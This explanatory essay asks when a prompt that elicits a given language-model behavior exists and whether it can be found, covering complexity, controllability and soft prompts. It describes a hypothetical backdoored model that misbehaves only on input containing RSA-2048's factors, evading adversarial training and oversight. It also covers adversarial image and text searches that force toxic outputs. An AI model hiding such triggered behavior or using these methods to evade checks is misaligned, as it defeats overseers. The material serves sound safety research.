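# Whether an eliciting prompt exists and whether anyone can find it

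## What does it mean that a prompt exists but cannot be found?

An eliciting prompt is an input that makes a given language model show a specified behavior, such as printing a particular sentence. Testers look for these prompts to learn what a model will do in situations they have not thought to try. If they find none, either none exists or their search missed one that does.

A prompt that elicits a behavior can exist even if nobody can find it. Suppose a model behaves normally on every input except text that contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. Nobody has published those factors. Hubinger (2019) discusses this example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* and credits it to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In adversarial training, developers train a second system, the adversary, to find inputs on which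 a model misbehaves, and then penalize the model for misbehaving on them. Here the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to find such an input, so training would never penalize the bad behavior, yet the factors may well become public while the model is in use.

The eliciting prompt in this example exists, fits on a page and takes a moment to check. Nobody can write it.

### Language models as functions

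A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary, V, is a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in V comes next, so it is a function from token sequences to probability distributions over V. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it. Once the weights are fixed, the same sequence always gives the same probabilities.

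To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different replies. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with a fixed rule for ties, so the whole output is a function of the prompt, F(x), apart from small rounding differences between machines.

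An exact definition of an eliciting prompt also needs a test B, which returns yes or no for any output, and a set X of allowed prompts, such as all sequences of up to 20 tokens. A prompt x in X is eliciting if B(F(x)) is yes. If decoding is random, a prompt can instead count as eliciting when the share of replies showing the behavior reaches a threshold, such as half.

The choice of X affects how hard the search is. If the target is the sentence "The teapot is on the roof", a request to repeat it will usually work. A search is needed only when X excludes prompts that contain the target, or when plain requests don't produce the behavior. In the RSA-2048 example, X has to allow prompts of a few hundred tokens, because each factor should have about 309 digits and the pair takes a little over 200 tokens at three digits per token.

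### Existence, search and checking

The decision problem is to determine whether X contains an eliciting prompt, and the search problem is to produce one. A third task is to check a given prompt by running the model on it and applying B. Checking is easy when B compares two strings but harder when B requires judgment, as with the "unacceptable" behavior that concerned Hubinger, a category that excludes honest mistakes.

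Prompts have a maximum length, so the decision problem can always be answered in principle by trying them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10⁷³ years.

A tester doesn't have to try every prompt in X if eliciting prompts are common. Let p be the fraction of prompts in X that elicit the behavior. A tester who draws prompts at random needs 1/p tries on average to find one. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p tries and about 95% after 3/p. If one in a million of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token prompts works, then about 10⁸⁴ prompts work, and the tester needs a million tries on average. If exactly one works, the tester needs about 10⁹⁰. A proof that an eliciting prompt exists holds in both cases, so it gives little information about how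 long the search will take. The value of p also depends on how the tester draws prompts. Random token sequences are nearly always gibberish, so they may almost never elicit a behavior that many ordinary English questions bring out.

A fast method that answered every decision question about a model could also be used to find an eliciting prompt, because those questions include "is there an eliciting prompt that begins with these tokens?" A tester could go through the possible first tokens until the answer was yes, keep that token, and repeat the process for each later position. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, finding a 20-token prompt would take at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 questions. Someone can therefore know that a prompt exists and be unable to find it only if they learned that it exists in some other way and have no fast method for answering the rest of the questions.

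Number theory provides such a route for RSA-2048. If N is an odd prime, 2 raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. For N = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves remainder 4, so 15 is not prime. This proves that 15 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 3 and 5. Computers run tests of this kind on 617-digit numbers like RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second. Mathematicians therefore know that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors, and so that the eliciting prompt exists, but they cannot answer the follow-up questions, such as whether one of the factors begins with the digits 15.

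Checking a proposed answer is just as quick. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored a smaller challenge number, RSA-896, with the help of the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors, which any reader can multiply to check the result. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Scientific American described a similar check for RSA-260, which Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored that month. Readers can use a calculator to divide the number by the 130-digit factor Lu supplied.

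### How to count the cost

To measure the effort of a search, researchers count either model calls or arithmetic operations. A model call is one run of the model on one prompt, the natural unit for someone who pays per request. Counting arithmetic operations also captures the work within and between calls. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 2.8 × 10¹¹ operations to read a 20-token prompt. Reading a million such prompts takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a processor that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second can do in less than five minutes.

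The two measures can differ enormously. In the RSA-2048 example, a tester could factor the number first and then call the model once. The search would be the smallest possible when measured in model calls, however much computation the factoring took.

The best published method for factoring numbers of this size is the general number field sieve, and the work it needs grows roughly as exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)). That is about 2⁸² operations for RSA-896 and 2¹¹⁷, or 10³⁵, for RSA-2048. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records, factoring RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. By the formula, RSA-2048 would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work, or about 10¹² GPU-years. This estimate leaves out memory limits and lower-order terms, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Ivezic (2026),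 in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also judged that RSA-2048 was still out of reach for ordinary computers.

Even so, the sieve's 10³⁵ operations are far fewer than the tries blind guessing would need. Only two of the 10³⁰⁹ strings of 309 digits are factors of RSA-2048, so random sampling would need about 5 × 10³⁰⁸ tries. The sieve needs less work because it exploits the structure of numbers. The size of a prompt space is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to search, because the difficulty also depends on what structure the searcher can use.

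Whether a prompt can be found depends partly on the searcher's access to the model. With white-box access, the searcher can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift under small changes to the input. With black-box access, the searcher can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access usually helps a great deal, but it does not reveal the prompt in the RSA-2048 example. A searcher who understood every weight would find the 617-digit number and a circuit that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with that number, but would not find the factors, because the model does not contain them. Trial and error does not bring the searcher closer either, since a guess with one wrong digit gets the same normal reply as a guess with 300 wrong digits. The searcher could expose the bad behavior by rewiring the circuit so that it always runs, but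 would still not have a prompt for the original model.

### Polynomial time, NP and one-way functions

Computer scientists describe difficulty by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Schoolbook multiplication runs in polynomial time because doubling the number of digits quadruples the work, and multiplying two 309-digit numbers takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. Trying every prompt takes longer than polynomial time because each extra token multiplies the work by 32,000. The number field sieve's running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than that of a full enumeration.

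NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Deciding whether a model has an eliciting prompt of at most k tokens is in NP as long as prompts and outputs stay reasonably short and B is quick to apply. The prompt is the proof, and we check it by running the model. In its general form the problem is NP-complete, which means it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A no answer may not have a short proof. The obvious proof is a list of all 10⁹⁰ prompts with their outputs.

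NP-completeness describes difficulty in the worst case. If NP contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves, as nearly all computer scientists expect, then every algorithm for an NP-complete problem is slow on some instances, though it may be fast on most instances that arise in practice. Cryptographers need a stronger kind of difficulty. Their basic tool is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but for which every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives a randomly generated output. Multiplication of two large random primes is the standard candidate, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Factoring is thought to be hard because decades of attempts have produced no fast algorithm for ordinary computers, although a large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. Whoever chooses the two primes already knows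 the factors, and backdoors that only a key holder can trigger are based on the same idea.

These definitions all concern inputs of growing length, so no single number counts as hard under them. A very short program that prints the factors of RSA-2048 exists, just as the eliciting prompt does, but no one can write it down. Calling the prompt unfindable is therefore a claim about what people know and what resources they have at a certain date.

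That claim is less settled in late 2026 than it used to be. In November, a rumor spread that an AI lab had broken RSA-2048. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that the agency was reviewing the rumor and that no lab had confirmed it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, with no immediate threat to the public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the US standards agency has named an algorithm. Outsiders cannot rule out an unpublished shortcut for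 factoring. If one exists and someone who has it publishes the factors, the eliciting prompt will become easy to write without any change to the model, and the thought experiment will need a harder puzzle.

### Describing a prompt that nobody can write

RSA-2048 is one convenient example. Hubinger extends the argument to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, since a model could make its behavior depend on any such condition.

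As a remedy, Christiano proposes letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing one. Hubinger, who develops the proposal, calls such a description a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. For the proposal to work, an adversary must be able to find a damning description easily whenever there is one, and a model must be able to behave well under every description without great difficulty. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make this model do harm", which no model could pass.

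Checking then becomes harder. Nobody can run the model on a description, so an overseer has to predict what the model would do from its internals, and Hubinger acknowledges that the overseer cannot draw even one sample of the inputs in question. Hubinger hopes that the overseer, as a strengthened version of the model, can identify every condition that the model can identify. This depends heavily on tools for reading a network's internals. A network can compute a simple rule in a very roundabout way, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is a hard problem in general.

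A description may also fit no input, in which case the developers would be penalizing the model for something that could never happen. This objection doesn't apply to RSA-2048, whose factors provably exist, but it can apply to other conditions. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits, and a model might misbehave only on text for which all 512 bits are zero. Cryptographers expect that some text fits, because there are vastly more texts than 512-bit strings. No one has proved it, so the decision problem for this model is open.

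## When must an eliciting prompt exist?

In the RSA-2048 example, number theory guarantees that an eliciting prompt exists. For most behaviors, the guarantee has to come from a property of the model, such as its ability to copy text or a small chance that it shows the behavior unprompted. Some existence proofs also produce the prompt, but others don't help the tester find it.

### Reachable outputs

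In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) describe prompting in terms of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They start from a text x₀ that the tester cannot change, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. The tester chooses a prompt u to put in front of it. An output y is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model continue with exactly y. The reachable output set R(x₀) contains every reachable y, and Rᵏ(x₀) contains those reachable with prompts of at most k tokens. The definition assumes greedy decoding, because random sampling gives every token a positive probability, so any output could follow any prompt.

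A model is fully controllable if every output is reachable from every x₀. Nobody can test that directly, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of pairs (x₀, y) if, for a randomly drawn pair, the probability that Rᵏ(x₀) does not contain y is at most ε. For example, if ten-token prompts reach the target in 970 of 1,000 pairs, the model is k-ε controllable on that dataset with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

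A search can miss a prompt that exists, so searches such as the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues give only lower bounds on the reachable set. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes that upper bounds have to come from theory.

Sampling offers an intermediate, statistical guarantee. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates reachable sets from sampled inputs and reports that current models are rarely controllable even on simple tasks. *Controllable AI* (2026) estimates, at 95% confidence, that the controllable set for one task with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, covered barely half of the output range after five turns of feedback. This kind of guarantee depends on how the testers draw their inputs, and it cannot rule out an output that only one input in 10⁹⁰ produces.

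### What one attention layer cannot produce

Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper bound, for a single attention layer. Attention is the part of a language model in which token positions exchange information. At each position, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors that it computes from the tokens. Suppose the tester controls k tokens and the rest come from x₀. At a given position in x₀, let g be the total weight of the fixed tokens and h the total weight of the tester's tokens, before the layer scales the weights to add up to 1. The output is then

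(g·a + h·b) / (g + h),

where a is the output without any prompt and b is the average contribution of the tester's tokens.

Now suppose the tester wants the output y\*. The vector a has a part that points along y\* and a part a⊥ at right angles to it. To produce y\*, the tester's tokens have to cancel the second part, so h times the length of b must be at least g times the length of a⊥. Each of the k tokens has a weight of at most eˢ and contributes a vector of length at most σᵥM. No prompt of k tokens can therefore produce y\* if

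‖a⊥‖ > k · eˢσᵥM / g.

Here M is the greatest length of the tester's token vectors, Mₓ is the greatest length of the fixed token vectors, and d is the dimension of the keys. The largest singular values of the layer's value, query and key matrices are σᵥ, σ_q and σ_key, and each is the most that its matrix can stretch a vector. The exponent s is σ_q · σ_key · M · Mₓ / √d. Anyone with the weights can compute all of these quantities.

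If the right-hand side comes to 0.5k and a⊥ has length 4, for instance, no prompt shorter than eight tokens can work. The theorem can only exclude outputs, so it doesn't show whether a longer prompt would work, and it can't supply a prompt. The bound loosens quickly as the singular values grow, because they appear in an exponent. Raising s from 1 to 10 makes it about 8,100 times looser. A full model stacks many such layers with other computations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to that case as an open problem.

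### Prompts that spell out or compute the output

If a model obeys the instruction "repeat this text", then nearly any short output y has a prompt that elicits it. That prompt is the instruction followed by y, so the tester doesn't have to search for it and can check it by running the model once. If the instruction takes c tokens and y takes n, the prompt has n + c tokens.

The argument assumes that the model copies exactly, which current models do not always do. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports that models fail even on plain instructions such as "Copy the following sequence exactly." According to *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), models that copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues trained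 several models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that varied by model, then fell abruptly.

If a model fails to copy a text from its prompt, a different prompt may still produce that text. For example, "write the letter b 300 times" may work where asking the model to copy a string of 300 b's fails. A model may also decline to repeat certain texts. Testers often exclude prompts that contain the target, and then they need a prompt that leads to the target without stating it.

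One such prompt is a program that computes the output. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has a prompt for every computable function. The prompt lists instructions for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction tells the machine to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. The transformer runs the program by writing each step as intermediate text. A computation that takes t steps on a standard Turing machine takes the transformer on the order of t log t steps.

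This proof is constructive too. Anyone who can program a function can write the prompt for it. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention, so the proof guarantees nothing about a trained model. A prompt that is easy to write can also be useless. Anyone could encode trial division in a prompt that would make their transformer output the two factors of RSA-2048, but only after around 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

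### Amplifying a rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that a long enough prompt can make a rare behavior dominant. They state the result in the abstract for any behavior that the model shows with some probability, but the theorem needs stronger assumptions.

Take a model that writes restaurant reviews and is nearly always polite. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (here, very rude) to +1 (very polite) and treat the unprompted model as a mixture of two writers:

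P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The text comes from the rude writer P₋ with a small probability α, and otherwise from the polite writer P₊. The theorem has two main conditions. First, after any prompt, the average score of the rude writer's next sentence must be at most γ, a negative number. Second, the two writers must remain distinguishable, meaning that in text by the rude writer, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must exceed β on average.

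A prompt s then works as evidence about who is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the rude writer after the prompt are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If the prompt consists of sentences from P₋, each one raises the logarithm of these odds by more than β on average. The model then continues in the same manner. Wolf and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, some prompt of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

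sentences brings the average score of the next sentence below γ + ε. With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.9, so five sentences are enough. If α is one in a billion billion, the formula gives 9.0. The length grows only with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity, but it is inversely proportional to β, so with β = 0.5 the first prompt would need 49 sentences.

Defenses make the eliciting prompt longer but don't eliminate it. If developers sample n replies and show only the best-scoring one, the bound on its length grows by (log n)/β sentences, or about one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5. Under further assumptions, a fixed opening instruction that encourages good behavior raises the required length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

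The theorem depends mainly on the mixture assumption. A model that makes each sentence rude with probability one in a million, regardless of what came before, has a positive probability of rudeness, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no persistently rude component. Its probability of producing n rude sentences in a row shrinks toward zero as n grows, whereas in a mixture that probability would stay near α or above. So α measures how often the model takes up a lasting manner of writing, not the chance of a single bad sentence. Wolf and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether trained models divide into such components.

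The proof constructs its prompt by sampling from P₋, and most samples work if they are long enough. However, nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could run the unprompted model until text from the rare component appeared, but that takes 1/α tries on average. For two traits in Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of log(1/α) between 18 and 30, or between 66 million and 10 trillion tries. A prompt of a few sentences can therefore exist even though finding it this way takes a very large number of tries. In the RSA-2048 example, the rare component consists of texts that contain the factors, and drawing a sample from it is as hard as factoring the number.

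In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues replaced P₋ with a copy of the model trained to show the behavior. For agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated from the theory that a prompt would need about three sentences, and prompts sampled from the copy took effect at a similar length. This result supports the account of how evidence accumulates in a prompt, but it does not confirm that the original model is a mixture, because the copy is a separate model.

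### Counting the prompts

Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one output, so for a vocabulary of size |V|, prompts of k tokens can produce at most |V|ᵏ different outputs. With a two-token vocabulary, there are four two-token prompts but eight three-token outputs, so no two-token prompt elicits at least four of those outputs.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the shortfall is far larger. There are about 10⁴⁵ ten-token prompts and about 10⁵⁴ twelve-token outputs, so the prompts can produce at most one in a billion of those outputs. Including shorter prompts raises this limit by only 0.003%. The limit applies to every model, regardless of training.

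Random decoding changes little. Meyer and colleagues point out that if a prompt gives an output a probability above 50%, each token in the output also has a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would produce the same output. At a lower threshold of 10%, one prompt can elicit at most ten outputs, which raises the limit tenfold. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this bound.

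The counting and copying arguments together nearly determine how long a prompt has to be for a typical output. For all but about one in a billion outputs of n tokens, the shortest eliciting prompt has at least n − 1 tokens. If the model copies reliably, n + c tokens are enough.

But the outputs that interest testers are rarely typical. A request for the first thousand digits of pi takes about ten tokens and may produce an output a hundred times as long. The bound limits how many outputs short prompts can produce, but it does not show which ones. To prove that no ten-token prompt produces a particular output, a tester might have to run all 10⁴⁵ such prompts.

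### Outputs that no prompt reaches

A few outputs are easy to prove unreachable. To choose the next token, a model computes a vector from the text so far and scores each token by multiplying that vector with the token's weight vector. If one token's weight vector is a weighted average of others, its score is the same average of their scores and can never be the highest, so no prompt can make greedy decoding produce that token.

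In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that can never get the highest score, whatever vector the model computes. Their method is exact and also handles the constant terms many models add to the scores. They found such tokens in 13 translation models but in none of the seven language models they tested. The affected tokens were mostly rare and noisy. A token that passes this test may still be unreachable, because there may be no prompt that produces the vector it needs.

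Meyer and colleagues prove more broadly that a transformer can produce only finitely many different outputs, even with prompts of unlimited length. They assume that the network gives the same output for two prompts whose token vectors have nearly the same distribution. They make this assumption because attention takes averages. Replacing one token in a million-token prompt shifts an evenly weighted average by about a millionth, and rounding eventually erases such differences.

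Meyer and colleagues call this assumption non-trivial, and the limit they derive from it is very high. It is a number raised to the power (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈ, where d is the dimension of the token vectors, r their maximum length and ε the precision of the arithmetic. Even if the expression in brackets is only 3 and d is 1,000, the exponent is about 10⁴⁷⁷. Meyer and colleagues take the sudden failures in their copying experiment as a sign that the real limits are much lower. These failures don't prove it, since a model that fails to copy a string may still produce it in response to another prompt.

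### One prompt for many queries

Developers usually want one prompt to work in front of many different queries, which is harder than producing one output. Yu and colleagues study this case. In their definition, a prompt solves a task if the model gives the right answers a high enough average log-probability when the prompt comes before each query.

If no query is the beginning of another and the answers have a maximum length, then some transformer designed for those queries has a suitable prompt for every possible set of answers. The proof assigns a different prompt to each set of answers, as in a codebook, and builds a network that stores the whole codebook. The designer can look up the right prompt, but someone who has only the weights would need another way to find it.

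Without a maximum answer length, hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some queries, no transformer has a suitable prompt for every set of answers. The proof uses two queries of equal length whose answers share the same very long text but end in different tokens. By the counting argument, the shared text can be one that no short prompt produces. Long prompts fail because the query is a tiny part of the context by the final token, so the model's predictions after the two queries are almost identical. It therefore cannot give both correct final tokens a probability above 55%. The theorem does not rule out using a separate prompt for each query.

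The same dilution limits very long prompts in general. If a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, and it makes the model give that answer to one query, the model is almost as likely to give it to any other query with the same length and final token. If four queries share their length and final token but have different answers, such a prompt cannot give every right answer a probability much above one in four.

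Yu and colleagues consider prompts whose length grows more slowly than the answer's, such as 100 tokens for an answer of 10,000 and 1,000 tokens for an answer of a million. As answers get longer, the effect of such a prompt on the average log-probability per token shrinks toward zero. The effect on the whole answer can still be large, since an increase of 0.01 per token over 10,000 tokens multiplies the answer's probability by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A short prompt can also change the first few words of a reply and thereby change the rest, an effect that the average for one fixed answer does not measure.

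All these results describe what happens as lengths grow without limit, and dilution may set in only at very long lengths. If attention scores lie between −5 and 5, one token among n can receive up to about 22,000/n of the attention, so its share is guaranteed to be below 1% only when n exceeds about 2.2 million. Yu and colleagues also show that prompts whose length is a fixed multiple of the answer's can avoid both weaknesses, but they prove this only for transformers they construct for the purpose.

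## Does reaching an output with embedding vectors show that words can reach it?

A tester with white-box access can feed embedding vectors directly into a language model. This makes it much easier to search for an input that produces a target output, and for some targets a theorem guarantees that such vectors exist. But the vectors may not correspond to any text, so finding them doesn't prove that an eliciting prompt exists.

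A language model starts by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers that it looks up in a fixed table. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, d is 2,048 and the table has 128,256 rows, one per token. Each embedding is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and a hard prompt can use only those 128,256 points. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that can lie anywhere in the space. The rest of the network does arithmetic on vectors, so it runs equally well on vectors that match no token. A tester can improve a soft prompt by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all of its numbers so that the target becomes more probable. This doesn't work on a hard prompt, because a slightly changed embedding would no longer match any token.

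### Why every output vector has an input vector

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers of the usual design are surjective when both inputs and outputs are sequences of vectors. Most current language models consist of layers of the form

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

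Here f is either an attention layer or a small feed-forward network. LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard length and then applies a fixed stretch and shift. Engineers call this arrangement pre-layer normalization because LN comes before f. The separate x term, the residual connection, carries the input forward unchanged.

Normalized vectors have a limited length and f is continuous, so f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M, however long x is. When x is much longer than M, it therefore makes up most of the sum x + f(LN(x)). In one dimension, suppose f(LN(x)) always lies between −3 and 3 and the target is 10. The output is at most 9 at x = 6 and at least 11 at x = 14. Since the output changes continuously, it must equal 10 somewhere in between.

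In higher dimensions, the same idea needs the Brouwer degree, which counts the solutions of g(x) = y inside a large ball, giving each one a plus or minus sign. The degree stays the same while g changes gradually, as long as no solution crosses the ball's surface. The map that leaves every x where it is has exactly one solution, x = y, so its degree is 1. Raising t from 0 to 1 in x + t·f(LN(x)) gradually changes this map into the full layer. If the ball's radius is greater than ‖y‖ + M, every point on its surface is mapped to a vector longer than y throughout the change, so no solution can cross. The layer's degree is therefore also 1. It would be 0 if there were no solutions, so at least one exists.

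The proof assumes only that f is continuous, so training cannot remove the property. It also applies to whole sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is surjective.

Without the residual connection and the normalization, the property can fail. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero in its middle layer. If all the weights leading from that layer to one output number are positive, that number can never fall below its constant term. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never goes far below zero, has the same problem. In plain softmax attention, some weights make a long vector put almost no attention on itself, so the layer can't produce very long output vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab show that these failures occur for a substantial set of weights, though not for all.

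### From vectors to generated text

A tester can make a model choose a certain token by aiming for an output vector that points strongly in that token's direction. This works for any token that scores higher than all others when the output vector points in its direction. Jiang and Haghtalab tried the approach on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles and 25 strings of random tokens. They found suitable input vectors for all 45, taking about ten seconds per token.

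Unlike prompting, this experiment used one input vector for each output token and read the whole output from the final layer at once. In ordinary generation the model also takes its own output as input, and Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a transformer that feeds its output vectors back in is never surjective, even over two steps. The layers can move a vector by at most some distance C, so the second output always lies within C of the first. This result concerns vectors, so it doesn't identify a sentence that the model cannot write.

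The larger gap is between vectors and tokens. Hard prompts of a given length can reach only finitely many output vectors, so the input that the theorem guarantees need not correspond to any token. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results hold in embedding space and don't directly apply to prompts. The results apply more directly to image generators that start from random noise and robot controllers that take sensor readings, because those inputs are already continuous.

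Jiang and Haghtalab also caution that the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to search for the input, and that finding it may be intractable in the worst case. They don't consider this difficulty a safeguard, because an attacker only has to succeed in some cases. The search was easy in GPT-2 because each position depends only on earlier ones, so they could find the input vectors one at a time.

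### How much one vector can hold

Soft prompts can also steer ordinary generation. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one vector in front of a text, froze the model's weights and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the text as probable as possible. They counted a text as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, given the vector and the preceding tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could store up to 1,568 tokens of text from books or 792 tokens of random words.

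The limits differ because a model can guess much of an ordinary passage without the vector. So Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, it removed about 4,900 bits for book passages and 4,500 for random words, so the vector's capacity is nearly the same for both.

A token carries far less information than a vector. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, and choosing one from Llama's 128,256 conveys about 17. At 17 bits per token, a hard prompt would need almost 290 tokens to convey 4,900 bits. In theory, a vector could hold even more, since a Llama-3.2-1B embedding has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each. That is 32,768 bits, or as much as about 1,930 tokens convey. Kuratov and colleagues measured a gain of about 2,100 bits on book passages in that model, around 6% of the maximum.

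The limits on what a transformer can output also apply to soft prompts. For a prompt of m vectors, Meyer and colleagues prove a tighter limit of (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs, where r is again the maximum length of a vector and ε the precision. The surjectivity results are compatible with this bound only because they assume exact arithmetic and vectors of any length. The bound implies that the longest text most soft prompts can reproduce grows in proportion to m. Meyer and colleagues checked this with one to five vectors in the model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Across seven models, the theoretical growth rate was 8 to 20 times the measured one.

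The counting argument shows that a short soft prompt can produce many outputs that no equally short hard prompt can. Yu and colleagues' incompleteness theorem for hard prompts also relies on there being too few short hard prompts to cover every output. But a longer hard prompt may still work. For example, a model that copies reliably can reproduce the 792 random tokens from a prompt of roughly 800 tokens. In such cases the soft prompt is much shorter, but words can produce the same output.

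### Images as soft prompts

Models that accept pictures let outsiders supply something close to a soft prompt. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so gradient descent works on them.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared searches over images with searches over text for inputs that would make a model produce toxic words or phrases. For the image search, they started from random pixels and adjusted them for up to 500 steps to make the reply likely to start with the target text. The image search succeeded every time on all the multimodal systems they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

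The text searches could change up to 30 tokens. The better of the two methods, ARCA, succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but in at most 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA model further trained as a chatbot. The other method, GBDA, never exceeded 16%. Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA both use Vicuna as their language model, so the contrast doesn't simply come from testing unrelated models.

However, the image searches had far more possible inputs than the text searches. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds about 1.2 million bits, compared with 450 for 30 tokens at 15 bits each. The encoder can also produce vectors far from every token. The image results therefore don't prove that there was a working prompt for the text searches to find.

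The failed text searches also don't show that no solution existed. The targets were only one to three tokens long, so the counting argument cannot rule one out. When Carlini and colleagues ran the text searches on GPT-2 problems they had already solved by brute force, ARCA solved only 11% with the original number of tokens and 31% with ten times as many. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search could control text-only models too, and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), published later in 2023, soon succeeded on Vicuna. The image results had correctly suggested that such prompts might exist, but confirming it required a text search.

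### Why rounding to the nearest token fails

An obvious way to turn a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) show in *Prompt Waywardness* that those tokens can reveal little about what the prompt does. They trained soft prompts that made GPT-2 perform five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also penalized each prompt for its distance from the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 of these texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences.

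On average, the nearest tokens matched the unrelated text with an overlap score of at least 94%, while accuracy fell by less than 2% relative to an unrestricted soft prompt. The one exception was a question-sorting task, where the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. One prompt rated film reviews as well as the unrestricted prompts did, even though its nearest tokens were those of a short piece of computer code. Prompts that stayed near a correct description of their task did no better than prompts near irrelevant text.

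Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors round to the same token. Rounding replaces each vector in the prompt with the vector of the nearest token, and a deep network can respond very differently to the two. Gradient descent made the loss low at the original vectors, but the loss may be high after rounding. Rounding also discards most of the information. Kuratov and colleagues stored each text in one vector for Llama-3.1-8B, but all of these vectors would round to at most 128,256 different prompts.

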